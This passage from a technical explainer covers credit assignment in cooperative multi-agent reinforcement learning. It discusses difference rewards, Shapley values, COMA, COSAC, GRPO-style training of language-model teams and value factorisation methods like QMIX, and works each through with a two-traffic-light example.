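Agents that learn from difference rewards stay on the crowded night because moving to a night with six visitors would earn them a negative reward. A seventh visitor would lower that night's total from 2.21 to 2.18. An equal share of a night's total is always positive and is largest on the emptiest night, so agents that learn from equal shares spread out until every night has about 24 visitors, which is far too many.

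This problem suits difference rewards because agents affect one another only through attendance, the formula is known, and each agent can compute its reward from the attendance on its own night.

Wolpert and Tumer's routing experiments were harder, because sending data through one router affects others further along. They compared their method with routers that each choose the lowest-cost path for their own traffic. In one network, adding a link raised the cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 with lowest-cost-path routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with difference rewards. Across all the networks, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with lowest-cost-path routing. However, in these tests a version of the method with full knowledge of the network's loads made about half the learning routers' decisions. When the learning routers made all their own decisions, they did worse than lowest-cost-path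 routing in the largest type of network.

### Dividing the gain with the Shapley value

The difference reward cannot divide a result among the agents, because its credits need not sum to the total. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, does divide it. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and credit each with the change in the team's result when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

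φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)].

The sum runs over every group C of agents other than i, including the empty group, and v(C) is what that group achieves without the rest. The factorial factor is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of C join before agent i.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the agents' credits sum to the whole team's result. The null-player axiom means that an agent gets zero credit if joining a group never changes that group's result. Symmetry means that two agents get equal credit if they contribute equally to every group. Additivity means that if the team's result is the sum of two separate results, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

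For the two lights, an absent light is one that holds, and each gain is relative to both lights holding. The gain is −4 with U alone, 4 with D alone, and 8 with both.

| Order | Credit to U | Credit to D |
|---|---|---|
| U, then D | −4 | 12 |
| D, then U | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 8 |

The Shapley value gives U nothing and D all 8 points, although U's difference reward was 4. The difference reward measures what the team would lose if U alone went back to holding while D kept releasing. The Shapley value measures U's share of the improvement over both lights holding. It gives half the weight to the order in which U releases first, when its release does harm.

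An engineer deciding whether U should keep releasing needs the difference reward. The Shapley value is more useful for splitting a bonus between the companies that supplied the two controllers, because the payments have to add up to the bonus.

The Shapley value can also be a bad training reward. U gets 0 whenever it holds. When it releases, it gets 0 if D releases and −4 if D holds. As long as D sometimes holds, U's average credit for releasing is negative, so U learns to hold. D learns to release, and the team ends up with −6 instead of −2. This could not happen here if U's release did no harm on its own, because U would then get positive credit for releasing whenever D releases.

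The exact Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. Difference rewards for n agents require the actual team reward and n alternatives, while Shapley values require the result for every possible group of agents. The number of groups doubles with each extra agent, from 4 for two lights to 1,024 for ten and about 1.1 trillion for forty. Training records contain only the full team's results, so a simulator or a learned model has to supply the other groups' results.

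Random sampling avoids most of this computation. The program draws some random orders, adds the agents one by one in each order, and averages their credits. The credits sum to the team's gain in every order, so the averages do too. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. For U, whose credit is −4 or 4, a hundred orders give a standard error of 0.4. Sampling reduces the number of groups, but the program still has to determine how each sampled group would have performed.

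### Learning the reward function

If no simulator can replay a moment with a different action, a model can learn to predict the team reward instead. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) presents two algorithms, one for when the reward function is known and one for when it is unknown.

Dr.Reinforce uses the known reward function to calculate, at each step, the average team reward over the agent's possible actions, weighted by the agent's current policy, with the other agents' actions fixed. It subtracts this average from the team reward received. It then adds up these differences over the rest of the episode, with the usual discounting, and makes actions followed by a high total more likely.

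Dr.ReinforceR trains a neural network to predict the team reward from the state and the joint action, and uses the predictions to compute the subtracted average. Each agent needs only one prediction for each of its possible actions. The method predicts rewards because they are easier to predict than action values. The network can learn from rewards the team actually received, whereas the target for an action value depends on other estimates that keep changing.

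Castellini and colleagues tested both algorithms on 10 × 10 grids, with ten runs per setting. In one task, agents spread out to cover landmarks, and in the other they followed a randomly moving prey. They compared the algorithms mainly with COMA, which subtracts a similar average but uses learned action values.

With the exact reward function, Dr.Reinforce learned good policies at every team size in the landmark task. Dr.ReinforceR did as well with three agents but fell behind in larger teams, where its predictions for unfamiliar situations became less accurate. In the prey task, Dr.ReinforceR stayed close to the exact version. It beat COMA in the larger teams of both tasks. With five or eight agents chasing the prey, COMA did worse than agents that simply learned from the team reward. Castellini and colleagues tuned the learning rates only on three-agent teams, so part of COMA's decline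 could come from unsuitable learning rates.

They also claim to prove that these differences leave the average policy gradient unchanged, but the proof leaves out the effect of an action on later states. Suppose U can clear a blocked road now, which makes the next team reward 0 instead of −10 whatever the lights do at that step. The subtracted average at the next step equals the reward whether or not U clears the road, so U's difference is zero either way and it gets no credit for clearing it. Wolpert and Tumer's version avoids this error because it also replaces the later states that the action affects. The convergence guarantee, to a local optimum, therefore does not hold in general for tasks with delayed effects.

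### Critics based on Shapley values

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, combined sampled Shapley values with a learned critic in an algorithm called SQDDPG. For each agent, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random group of teammates that joined before the agent.
2. Give the critic the state and the actions of the agent and this group, with zeros in place of everyone else's actions.
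3. Let the critic estimate directly how much the agent adds to the group.
4. Average the estimates over the sampled groups, and adjust the agent's policy to increase the average.

The environment provides only the team reward, so the algorithm trains all the critics together. It adds up the agents' credits and moves the sum towards the team reward plus the discounted sum of credits at the next step.

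This makes the sum accurate but does not determine how to divide it among the agents. When both lights release, credits of 0 and 8 fit the data just as well as 4 and 4. Training never compares the team's result with and without an agent, so the credits are not necessarily Shapley values, even if the critics predict the sum perfectly.

The original tests used small simulated teams. In one, three predators chased a prey, and Wang and colleagues checked whether predators closer to the prey got more credit. The correlation between closeness and credit was 0.32 for SQDDPG and 0.13 for COMA. Even for SQDDPG, closeness accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in credit, and closeness is itself a rough measure of contribution.

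In another test, each agent was a car that had to cross road junctions without colliding. On the hardest map, SQDDPG avoided all collisions in 87.0% of episodes, against 85.3% for COMA and 84.2% for MADDPG. On the easiest map, MADDPG was slightly ahead. These differences are small, and the results table gives no margins of error. In every test except the first task, SQDDPG sampled only one group per estimate.

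A later algorithm, SHAQ, learns a separate action value for each agent. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, train these values by reducing the error

R + γ Σ max Qᵢ(s′, ·) − Σ δᵢQᵢ(s, aᵢ).

R is the team reward. The factor δᵢ is 1 if agent i took the action it currently values most, and otherwise a learned number that depends on the values of randomly sampled groups of teammates. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which applies this line of work to energy networks, explains that SHAQ suits tasks with a limited set of actions and SQDDPG suits tasks with continuous actions. Checking whether an agent took its best action takes a lot of computation when actions are continuous.

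When every agent acts optimally, SHAQ's theory gives them all equal credit, whatever their roles. Each light would get 4 of the 8 points, whereas their exact Shapley values are 0 and 8. The theory's conditions also imply that every agent gets a positive share whenever the team's value is positive. This contradicts the null-player axiom, which gives nothing to an agent that contributes nothing. The derivation also assumes that no group's reward is negative, which U's −4 violates.

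SHAQ nevertheless trained teams well. In a game where it took two predators to capture a prey and a predator that tried alone was penalized, it succeeded at every penalty level tested. It also won more often than all the other methods on five of six harder StarCraft maps. These results support its training rule, but they are weak evidence that its credits measure contribution. Two predators that captured a prey together received nearly equal credits, 4.29 and 4.06, as the rule of equal shares predicts for any pair acting optimally.

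### Adding outside knowledge about who is helping

Difference rewards can be hard to learn from when the team reward is rare. If a team of robots is rewarded only for finishing a task, almost every difference reward is zero early in training. Castellini and colleagues report that Devlin and colleagues (2014) improved performance and learning speed by combining difference rewards with potential-based shaping.

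Shaping adds an extra reward for reaching promising states. The designer gives each state a potential ψ, such as a higher value for shorter queues, and the agent receives γψ(s′) − ψ(s) when it moves from s to s′. Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for those from the start and end:

[γψ(s₁) − ψ(s₀)] + γ[γψ(s₂) − ψ(s₁)] + ⋯ = γᵀψ(s_T) − ψ(s₀).

If the final state has zero potential, the total is −ψ(s₀), whatever the agent does. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it does not change which policies are best.

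*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of shaping but takes the potentials from a multimodal model, which can interpret images and text. At each decision, the model receives the current camera images of two robots and a description of the task, then judges which robot contributes more to the team or whether they contribute equally. It compares every pair of active robots twice, with the images in opposite orders, because an image's position sometimes biases a model's judgement.

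The method then fits a score cᵢ for each robot with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. It assumes that robot i beats robot j with probability

e^cᵢ / (e^cᵢ + e^cⱼ).

Another formula converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and each robot's share is its potential. With two robots, each one's share is the fraction of comparisons it wins, counting a tie as half. A robot that wins once and ties once gets 0.75. Since the method needs only comparisons between the robots present, it still works when some drop out.

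Wang and colleagues tested MARS-RA on three simulated tasks in which robots left the team when their batteries ran out and later returned. The team received a reward only at the end of each episode. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the comparisons and MAPPO to train the policies.

| Task | Robots | Success with MARS-RA | Success with MAPPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through a doorway | 2 | 52% | 2% |
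| Herd sheep | 3 | 68% | 6% |
| Collect balls | 4 | 46% | 3% |

MARS-RA also did better than COMA, SQDDPG and two other methods that use multimodal models. SQDDPG did relatively well with two robots but worse with more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to errors in its Shapley estimates. In a test with two real robots, policies trained in simulation got both through the doorway in 16 of 25 attempts without needing the multimodal model. In Overcooked, MARS-RA performed about as well as asking the model to score each agent directly, so pairwise comparison does not help in every task.

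The model's judgement is based on camera images from one moment and the written task description. It does not observe what would have happened without a particular robot. Gemini's judgements matched a more detailed reward, which measures each robot's progress, in 70% of comparisons, and GPT-5.1's did in 72%. Most errors occurred when all the robots were facing a wall. A robot that helps by staying out of the way might also get too little credit if it looks idle in the image.

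Wang and colleagues prove that the scores match Shapley values if the model's preferences already reflect the true Shapley values. They present this result only as a way to interpret the scores and do not test in their experiments whether the condition holds.

The shares also measure only relative contribution, so a robot gains only when its share rises relative to its teammates' shares. Because the shares always sum to one, the robots' extra rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 sum to −0.01 at every step before the last, whether the team is doing well or badly.

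The large improvement over MAPPO could come from better credit assignment or from more frequent feedback, since MAPPO on its own received almost no useful signal. A control that gave every robot the same score for the team's progress would help separate these explanations, but neither reduced version that Wang and colleagues tested does this.

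## Comparing an agent's action with the alternatives it had

Difference rewards need a default action, which can be hard to choose, and an extra simulation for every agent. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method that needs neither. COMA uses a learned critic to compare the value of an agent's action with the average value of all the actions its policy might have chosen.

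### How COMA computes credit

COMA trains one central critic for the whole team, which estimates the action value Q(s, a) of a joint action a in state s. At each step, the training program does the following for each agent i:

1. Give the critic the state, the other agents' actions and a label identifying agent i.
2. Read off one value for each action that agent i could have taken.
3. Average these values, weighted by agent i's policy, to get the counterfactual baseline.
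4. Subtract the baseline from the value of the action that agent i took.
5. Make that action more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The result of step 4 is agent i's advantage,

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ),

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, and hᵢ is everything agent i has observed and done so far. Because the other agents' actions are inputs, the critic needs only one output per action of agent i, rather than one per joint action.

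If both lights choose each action half the time, an accurate critic gives these credits:

| U | D | Team reward | U's baseline | U's credit | D's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | −10 | −12 | +2 | −2 |
| hold | release | −6 | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| release | hold | −14 | −12 | −2 | −6 |
| release | release | −2 | −4 | +2 | +6 |

Releasing earns U a credit of +2 when D releases and −2 when D holds. COMA's credit has the right sign in all four cases, whereas the shared score from the start of training (the team reward minus a baseline of −8) had the wrong sign for U whenever U held.

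Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient, even if the baseline is inaccurate. Once the state and the other agents' actions are fixed, the baseline is a constant, so it adds zero on average to agent i's gradient, by the same identity that allowed Le and Ta to drop early rewards. U's credit for releasing still averages zero while D acts at random, as it should. With U's release probability as the only parameter, COMA reduces the variance of the gradient estimate to 16, from 80 with the shared score.

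Foerster and colleagues conclude from older results on single agents that COMA converges to a local optimum if the critic has a suitable form and learns fast enough compared with the policies. A local optimum can still be poor, as in the climbing game.

### What the comparison holds fixed

U's credit shows whether its action was better than its usual behaviour, given what D did at that moment. It leaves out how D would have responded within the same step, but it accounts for later responses because the critic estimates all future rewards under the current policies. If U clears a blocked road, it gets credit for the reward this brings at the next step, a reward that the method of Castellini and colleagues can miss.

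The omission matters when agents act in turn. Suppose again that D sees U's action and copies it. U's credit is +2 when both release. It is also +2 when both hold, because holding was the better action given that D held. The credit gives U no reason to release, although the team gets −2 when U releases and −10 when it holds. The proof fails here because D's action, and therefore the baseline, depends on U's action.

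### Early success and later benchmarks

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The agents could see only as far as their weapons could reach, and all received the same reward. The researchers compared COMA with versions that lacked some of its parts, including one whose critics each received only a single agent's information. Another version used a central critic but subtracted a separately learned state value instead of the counterfactual baseline. The table shows the percentage of battles won after training.

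| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons and 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |
| Single-agent critics | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
| Central critic, state value | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |

Most of the improvement came from the central critic, which added 13 to 27 points. The counterfactual baseline added another 4 to 10 points, though the 95% intervals overlap on the map with three marines. On the last map, a rule under which units advanced and attacked one enemy at a time still won more often than COMA.

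COMA did much worse in later comparisons. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) found that IA2C, in which each agent learns separately with its own simple critic, significantly outperformed COMA in most tasks. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), COMA had one of the lowest scores overall. It was competitive in three tasks, but every algorithm performed poorly in two of them. MAPPO and MAA2C, whose central critics estimate only the value of the state, were among the most consistent.

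Researchers have proposed several causes:

- **Critic error.** COMA's critic has to value every alternative action in combination with whatever the other agents did, and most combinations are rare in the data. A critic that values only the state has an easier task. Limiting the critic to an agent's neighbourhood, as some traffic-light methods do, is one way to reduce the number of combinations.
- **Missing information.** *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out that using the state alone as the critic's input is incorrect when agents see only part of it. What an agent does next depends on what it has observed, so the same state can have different values. If U has seen an accident, for example, it may hold from now on, while a U that missed it may keep releasing.
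- **Noise from teammates.** *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that COMA's credit is only a sample, taken under one particular set of teammates' actions. In the example, U's gradient estimate is +4 whenever D releases and −4 whenever D holds, whatever U does. All the remaining variance therefore comes from D. The proposed remedy is a local critic that averages over teammates' actions.
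- **Noise from the agent's own exploration.** This is the part that a better baseline can reduce.

Foerster and colleagues thought the difficulty of exploring with many agents, rather than the central critic, limited COMA's scale. The benchmarks compare whole algorithms, so they do not show how much each cause contributes.

### The baseline with the least noise

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, calculated how much noise a team adds to an agent's gradient. They compared a critic that sees the joint action with one that gives the agent its exact value averaged over what the others might do. Without a baseline, the extra variance from using the joint action is at most

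(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²),

where n is the number of agents, ε is the largest size of any agent's advantage and B is the largest length of ∇log π. With COMA's baseline, the factor n − 1 disappears. The bound can still be large if one agent's action can make a big difference, for example by undoing its teammates' mistakes.

No baseline can remove the ±4 variation that D causes in the example, because a baseline changes only the variance due to the agent's own choice. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimises this part:

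b* = E[Q(s, a) · ‖∇log πᵢ(aᵢ)‖²] / E[‖∇log πᵢ(aᵢ)‖²].

COMA's baseline and the optimal baseline both average the values of agent i's actions. COMA weights each value by the action's probability, and the optimal baseline also weights it by the squared length of the gradient of the action's log-probability. This length is larger for rare actions, which move the policy further when they occur.

With two actions, this amounts to swapping the probabilities. Suppose D releases, and U releases 90% of the time. COMA's baseline is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−6) = −2.4, and the optimal one is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × (−6) = −5.6. If the policy's parameter is the log-odds of releasing, as is common, the gradient estimates are:

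| U's action | Probability | Estimate with COMA | Estimate with optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| release | 90% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| hold | 10% | 3.24 | 0.36 |

Both estimates average 0.36, but COMA's average depends on a rare large value, while the optimal baseline gives the same estimate every time. With more than two actions, some variance usually remains. In Kuba and colleagues' example with three actions, the optimal baseline reduces it from 1,015 to 673. The optimal baseline makes scores better for training but harder to interpret as credit, because U's score for releasing rises from 0.4 to 3.6 although releasing is no better than before.

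In StarCraft, the new baseline made COMA's training more stable and its rewards higher on three easy maps. Kuba and colleagues didn't test COMA on the harder maps because it does badly there. On those maps they added the baseline to a multi-agent version of PPO, and on one map the win rate rose from zero to 90%. With 27 agents, the variance of the gradient's length fell by 40%. The gains in simulated robots were smaller. For the three-joint Hopper, the standard deviation of the gradient's length fell only from 82.45 to 79.67, a drop smaller than the standard errors.

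These tests used five training runs per method, and the PPO version lacked its usual smoothing of advantages because the smoothing uses state values rather than action values. The theory also assumes an exact critic. The results are good evidence that variance was part of COMA's problem, but the baseline does not correct a critic that ranks actions wrongly.

### Credit when agents act in turn

Teams of language models often work in a fixed order. For example, a planner writes a plan, a programmer implements it and a reviewer checks the code, and the team gets one reward for the final program. A bad plan does most of its damage by affecting what the later agents do, and COMA's comparison would leave out this effect.

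Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, define the credit of the k-th agent as

Aₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁].

This credit is the expected team reward just after agent k acts minus the expected team reward just before, with both expectations averaging over later agents' responses. If D copies U, and U chooses at random, the expected reward before U acts is −6. Releasing raises it to −2, so U gets +4, and holding lowers it to −10, so U gets −4. Sequential policy updates use the same split, but here the later agents actually see the earlier actions.

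COSAC estimates this credit without a learned critic:

1. Run the team N times with the current policies and record the actions and team rewards.
2. Fit the team reward as a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. COSAC uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that favours small coefficients.
3. For agent k, keep its recorded action and those before it, let the later agents' policies generate new continuations, and score them with the fitted sum.
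4. Repeat this with agent k's own action also drawn afresh from its policy, and subtract the average score from that of step 3.

In the copying example, the regression's data contain only rounds in which both lights hold or both release. The regression splits the 8-point gap between these two kinds of round equally, giving 4 points to each light's release. U's credit for releasing is then +2 for its direct effect and +2 for its effect through D. The total of +4 is correct, but the split is arbitrary because the lights never acted differently from each other.

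The continuations require running the agents' policies again but need no new rewards, which helps when evaluating a program or asking a judge is expensive. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) introduces C3, which more directly runs the real continuation from the same point with a different action. C3 needs no reward model, but every rerun requires another evaluation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead removes an agent. When one model thinks and another solves, the thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward the solver gets from the question alone. Subtracting the solver's reward leaves the average gradient unchanged because its independent run does not depend on what the thinker wrote. *The Trace Is the State* objects that removing an agent puts the others in a situation they do not normally face, as an unrealistic default action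 does.

When agent 1's policy changes, the recorded data no longer match the new team. Sequential policy updates correct for this with noisy probability ratios. COSAC avoids these ratios by updating agents in the order they act. When agent k is updated, the later agents still have the policies that produced the data, and the comparison holds the earlier agents' actions fixed, so the credit for each recorded situation remains valid. However, agent k still learns from the mix of situations that the old policies created, which may differ from the mix it will face with the updated agents.

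**Errors in the fitted reward.** The credit is exact if the fitted sum matches the true expected reward. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the error in the credit otherwise depends on how much the misfit changes with agent k's action and how strongly that action changes the later agents' behaviour. With the original reward table and both lights choosing at random, a sum of separate terms gives D a credit of +4 for every release. The correct credit is +2 if U held and +6 if U released.

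They also bound the variance for rewards between −Rₘₐₓ and Rₘₐₓ:

2(1 + m)Rₘₐₓ² / (λ + Nκ) + 4m²B² / L.

Here m is the number of later agents, L is the number of continuations, λ is the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, B is the largest possible coefficient, and κ measures how well the recorded actions cover the possibilities. The first term grows in proportion to m and the second in proportion to m². For rewards up to 1, with 16 rounds, λ = 1, three later agents and four continuations, the guaranteed value of B is 2 and the second term is 36. True credits lie between −2 and 2, so their variance cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore shows what the noise depends on but gives little information about its size.

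### What COSAC achieved

The first tests used a simple game with four actions per agent and a known reward function. With 16 agents and no interactions in the reward, COSAC had half the mean squared error of C3 and a thirtieth that of MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same score. Deshmukh and colleagues then trained each method with the same number of reward evaluations. The table shows the average shortfall from the best possible reward, on a normalised scale.

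| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GRPO (same score for all) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| HA-GRPO (probability ratios) | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.253 |
| C3 (real reruns) | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |

More accurate credit helped learning much less than one would expect from the errors alone. With ten agents, COSAC's shortfall was only 18% smaller than MA-GRPO's. C3 had the second most accurate credit but learned worst, because its reruns used up most of the reward evaluations.

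Another game rewarded two agents only when their choices had the same parity, a reward that a sum of separate terms for each agent cannot represent. COSAC's shortfall in this game was 0.144, worse than MA-GRPO's 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of actions by different agents reduced COSAC's shortfall to 0.084. The number of these terms grows quickly, reaching 720 for ten agents with four actions each.

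The language-model tests were small. In one, four models with 0.6 billion parameters answered ten science questions in turn. When only a correct consensus earned the reward, COSAC's average reward during training was 0.721, against 0.663 for MA-GRPO. When each agent's correct answer counted separately, the averages were closer, at 0.757 for COSAC and 0.738 for MA-GRPO, and MA-GRPO had a slightly higher reward at the end of training.

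The other test trained a planner, implementer, reviewer and finaliser on ten programming tasks, with three runs per task. COSAC reduced the average shortfall by 61%, but one task accounted for 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. COSAC did better on four tasks, worse on four and tied on two. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of the 30 runs, and the overall difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). The researchers also measured the models on the same questions and tasks they trained them on, so the results concern learning speed rather than performance on new problems.

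To apply the regression to free text, Deshmukh and colleagues grouped similar outputs and treated each group as one action, but two plans in the same group may differ in the one detail that matters. Each agent acts only once, and the theory does not cover longer exchanges.

### Comparing whole attempts

Many language-model teams use a simpler comparison called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group's average takes the place of a critic.

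*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a main agent that plans and a sub-agent that searches the web. Its method, M-GRPO, runs eight attempts at each question and compares the main agent's final answers with one another. It separately compares each call to the sub-agent with all the calls from those eight attempts. Since the number of calls varies, the program randomly duplicates or drops calls until each attempt has eight, for a total of 64.

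Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, says that M-GRPO compares different team compositions, but the formulas Hong and colleagues give for it compare repeated attempts by the same team. The method does not replace one call while keeping everything else fixed, so its score does not measure what an individual call contributed.

The sub-agent's reward gives a weight of 0.1 to correct formatting, 0.4 to the main agent's final answer and 0.5 to another language model's judgement of the call. Suppose this judge scores calls from 0 to 1. A mediocre call rated 0.5 in a successful attempt earns 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.75, while a perfect call in a failed attempt earns 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The method also compares calls with different subtasks, so a call may score well because its search was easy. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first problem.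 They call the balance between the two larger weights crucial because more weight on the final answer adds noise, while more weight on the judge's score rewards calls that may not help the team.

On three benchmarks of web research and tool use (GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA), training both agents gave better results than training only the main agent. The two-agent system also reached a higher training reward than a single agent. Hong and colleagues present the gains as learning curves, without a table of scores. The two-agent system used twice as many processors as the single agent, and no comparison changed only the credit formula. The gains support training the sub-agent too, but they are weak evidence for this way of dividing credit.

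### Checking values for actions that nobody tried

COMA's credit is reliable only if the critic is accurate for joint actions that the team rarely or never tries. Suppose both lights have learned to release 99% of the time. They both hold in about one round in 10,000, so the critic has almost no data on that case. It may correctly predict −2 when both release, −6 when only U holds and −14 when only D holds. But if it adds the separate losses from holding (4 for U and 12 for D), it will predict −18 when both hold, instead of the true −10. When an accident forces D to hold, the critic will then rate U's release 4 points better than holding, although it is 4 points worse.

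The critic's average error can look excellent in this situation, because the average is dominated by rounds in which both lights release. A more useful check compares the critic with reruns:

1. Count how often each combination of actions occurs, and choose saved states that include rare ones, such as D holding after an accident.
2. Restore each state, make U release, and keep the other agents' actions at that step fixed.
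3. Let the current policies continue from there, and record the return.
4. Do the same with U holding, repeat both several times, and compare the average gap with the critic's.

The sign of the difference between the two actions' results matters most, because a wrong sign trains the agent to prefer the worse action. Testing both actions with the same random traffic takes far fewer runs to estimate the difference, because the noise from unrelated junctions cancels out.

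Zhang gives conditions under which such reruns measure credit without bias. The runs being compared must start from the same full state, including anything hidden, and use the same later policies, time horizon, reward and sources of randomness. A critic or language-model judge provides only a proxy for credit until someone has compared its estimates with such reruns. In language-model teams, feeding the same conversation back into a model may not restore its exact internal state, and it does not restore a website or database that the agents have changed. Rerunning the original action several times shows how much the results vary for these reasons alone.

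If the critic fails the check, the training program can collect more data by forcing the missing combinations in a simulator. It can also replace the critic's value for the chosen action with the return the team actually received, and keep the critic for the baseline. Errors in the baseline then add noise but no bias, though using real returns also adds randomness.

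## Splitting the team's value into one value per agent

COMA trains a policy for each agent and uses a central critic to score the agent's actions. Value factorisation learns action values instead of separate policies. Each agent i has a network that gives a value Qᵢ to each of its actions, and a combining function turns the values of the chosen actions into Q_tot, an estimate of the team's action value. The combining function is no longer needed after training, because each agent takes the action with the highest Qᵢ.

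This only works if the separate choices make up the best joint action:

argmax Q_tot(s, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)).

Here argmax means the action with the highest value, and hᵢ is agent i's history, as in COMA. This requirement, called the individual-global-max (IGM) condition, also makes training computationally feasible. Forty traffic lights with two actions each have 1.1 trillion joint actions, but with IGM a program can find the best one by comparing 40 pairs of values.

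### Adding the agents' values

*Value decomposition networks* (VDN), from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), use a plain sum:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + ⋯ + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

The sum satisfies the IGM condition because raising any agent's value raises the total. Training repeats four steps:

1. Each agent usually takes its highest-valued action and sometimes a random one. The program stores what happened, including the team reward, in a replay memory.
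2. The program draws a batch of stored steps and computes Q_tot for the recorded joint actions.
3. It computes a target, y = r + γ max Q_tot(s′, a′), with an older copy of the networks. Each agent's own maximum supplies its part of the best next joint action a′.
4. It adjusts all the agents' networks together to reduce (y − Q_tot)².

No step calculates any individual agent's contribution. In each round, every agent's value receives the same error, much as every agent receives the same team reward. The values come to differ only over many rounds, because together they have to fit all the results.

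A sum can miss how the two lights' actions interact. If the data contain all four joint actions equally often, the best additive fit is −12 whenever D holds and −4 whenever D releases. U's action appears irrelevant because its good and bad effects cancel. In the climbing game, the same kind of fit leads both agents to choose c, for a payoff of 5 instead of 11.

### QMIX

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, pointed out that the IGM condition does not require a sum. Any function will do if raising one agent's value never lowers the total:

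Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent.

QMIX learns this function as a neural network, called the mixing network, whose weights cannot be negative. Other networks take the full state as input and generate those weights, so each agent's influence on the total can vary by state. The state itself can raise or lower the total. Training works as in VDN, except that the error reaching each agent's network is multiplied by the slope ∂f/∂Qᵢ. An agent whose value barely affects the total in a given state therefore learns little from that training step.

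Rashid and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables, and then both agents choose A or B. The first table gives a reward of 7 whatever they choose. The second gives 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. After 5,000 episodes of random play, VDN's estimate for the best outcome in the second table was 6.51, so Agent 1 chose the first table and the team received 7. QMIX learned the payoffs almost exactly, and its team received 8.

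QMIX can represent the second table because B is always the better choice, whatever the other agent does. It cannot represent the two lights exactly, because U's better action depends on what D does at the same moment. Two monotonic fits are equally good:

| U | D | Team reward | Best sum | Monotonic fit 1 | Monotonic fit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | −10 | −12 | −12 | −10 |
| hold | release | −6 | −4 | −6 | −4 |
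| release | hold | −14 | −12 | −12 | −14 |
| release | release | −2 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Squared error | | | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Under fit 1, both lights release, which is the best outcome. In fit 2, U's action doesn't change the total when D releases. But when D holds, the total is −10 if U holds and −14 if U releases, so fit 2 must assign U a higher value for holding than for releasing. If U follows its own values, it would therefore hold, and the team would get −6.

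Each joint action's error is weighted by how often that action occurs in the data, so fit 1 is better if D releases more than half the time and fit 2 is better if D releases less. D usually learns to release first, which then leads U to the right action. The restriction also applies only to simultaneous choices. If U can observe that an accident has blocked D, its network can learn a separate set of values for that situation.

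### Relaxing the restriction

Three later methods try to find the best joint action even when no monotonic function fits.

**QTRAN** trains an unrestricted network for the joint value Q and requires that, for some offset V(s), the sum V(s) + ΣQᵢ equal Q at the joint action the agents prefer and be at least Q everywhere else. Suppose the offset is −2, and each light values releasing at 0 and holding at −4. The sums are then −2 when both release, −6 when only one holds, and −10 when both hold. They exceed Q only for U's lone release, where Q is −14, and the conditions allow this. However, QTRAN's training only penalises violations of the conditions, so it loses the strict IGM guarantee, as Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*.

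**Weighted QMIX** keeps the monotonic mixing network but changes which errors matter most. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, multiply each squared error by a weight w. In one version, w is 1 for the best joint action and a smaller number α for all the others. Because the best joint action is normally unknown, a practical version uses

w = 1 if Q_tot < y, and w = α otherwise.

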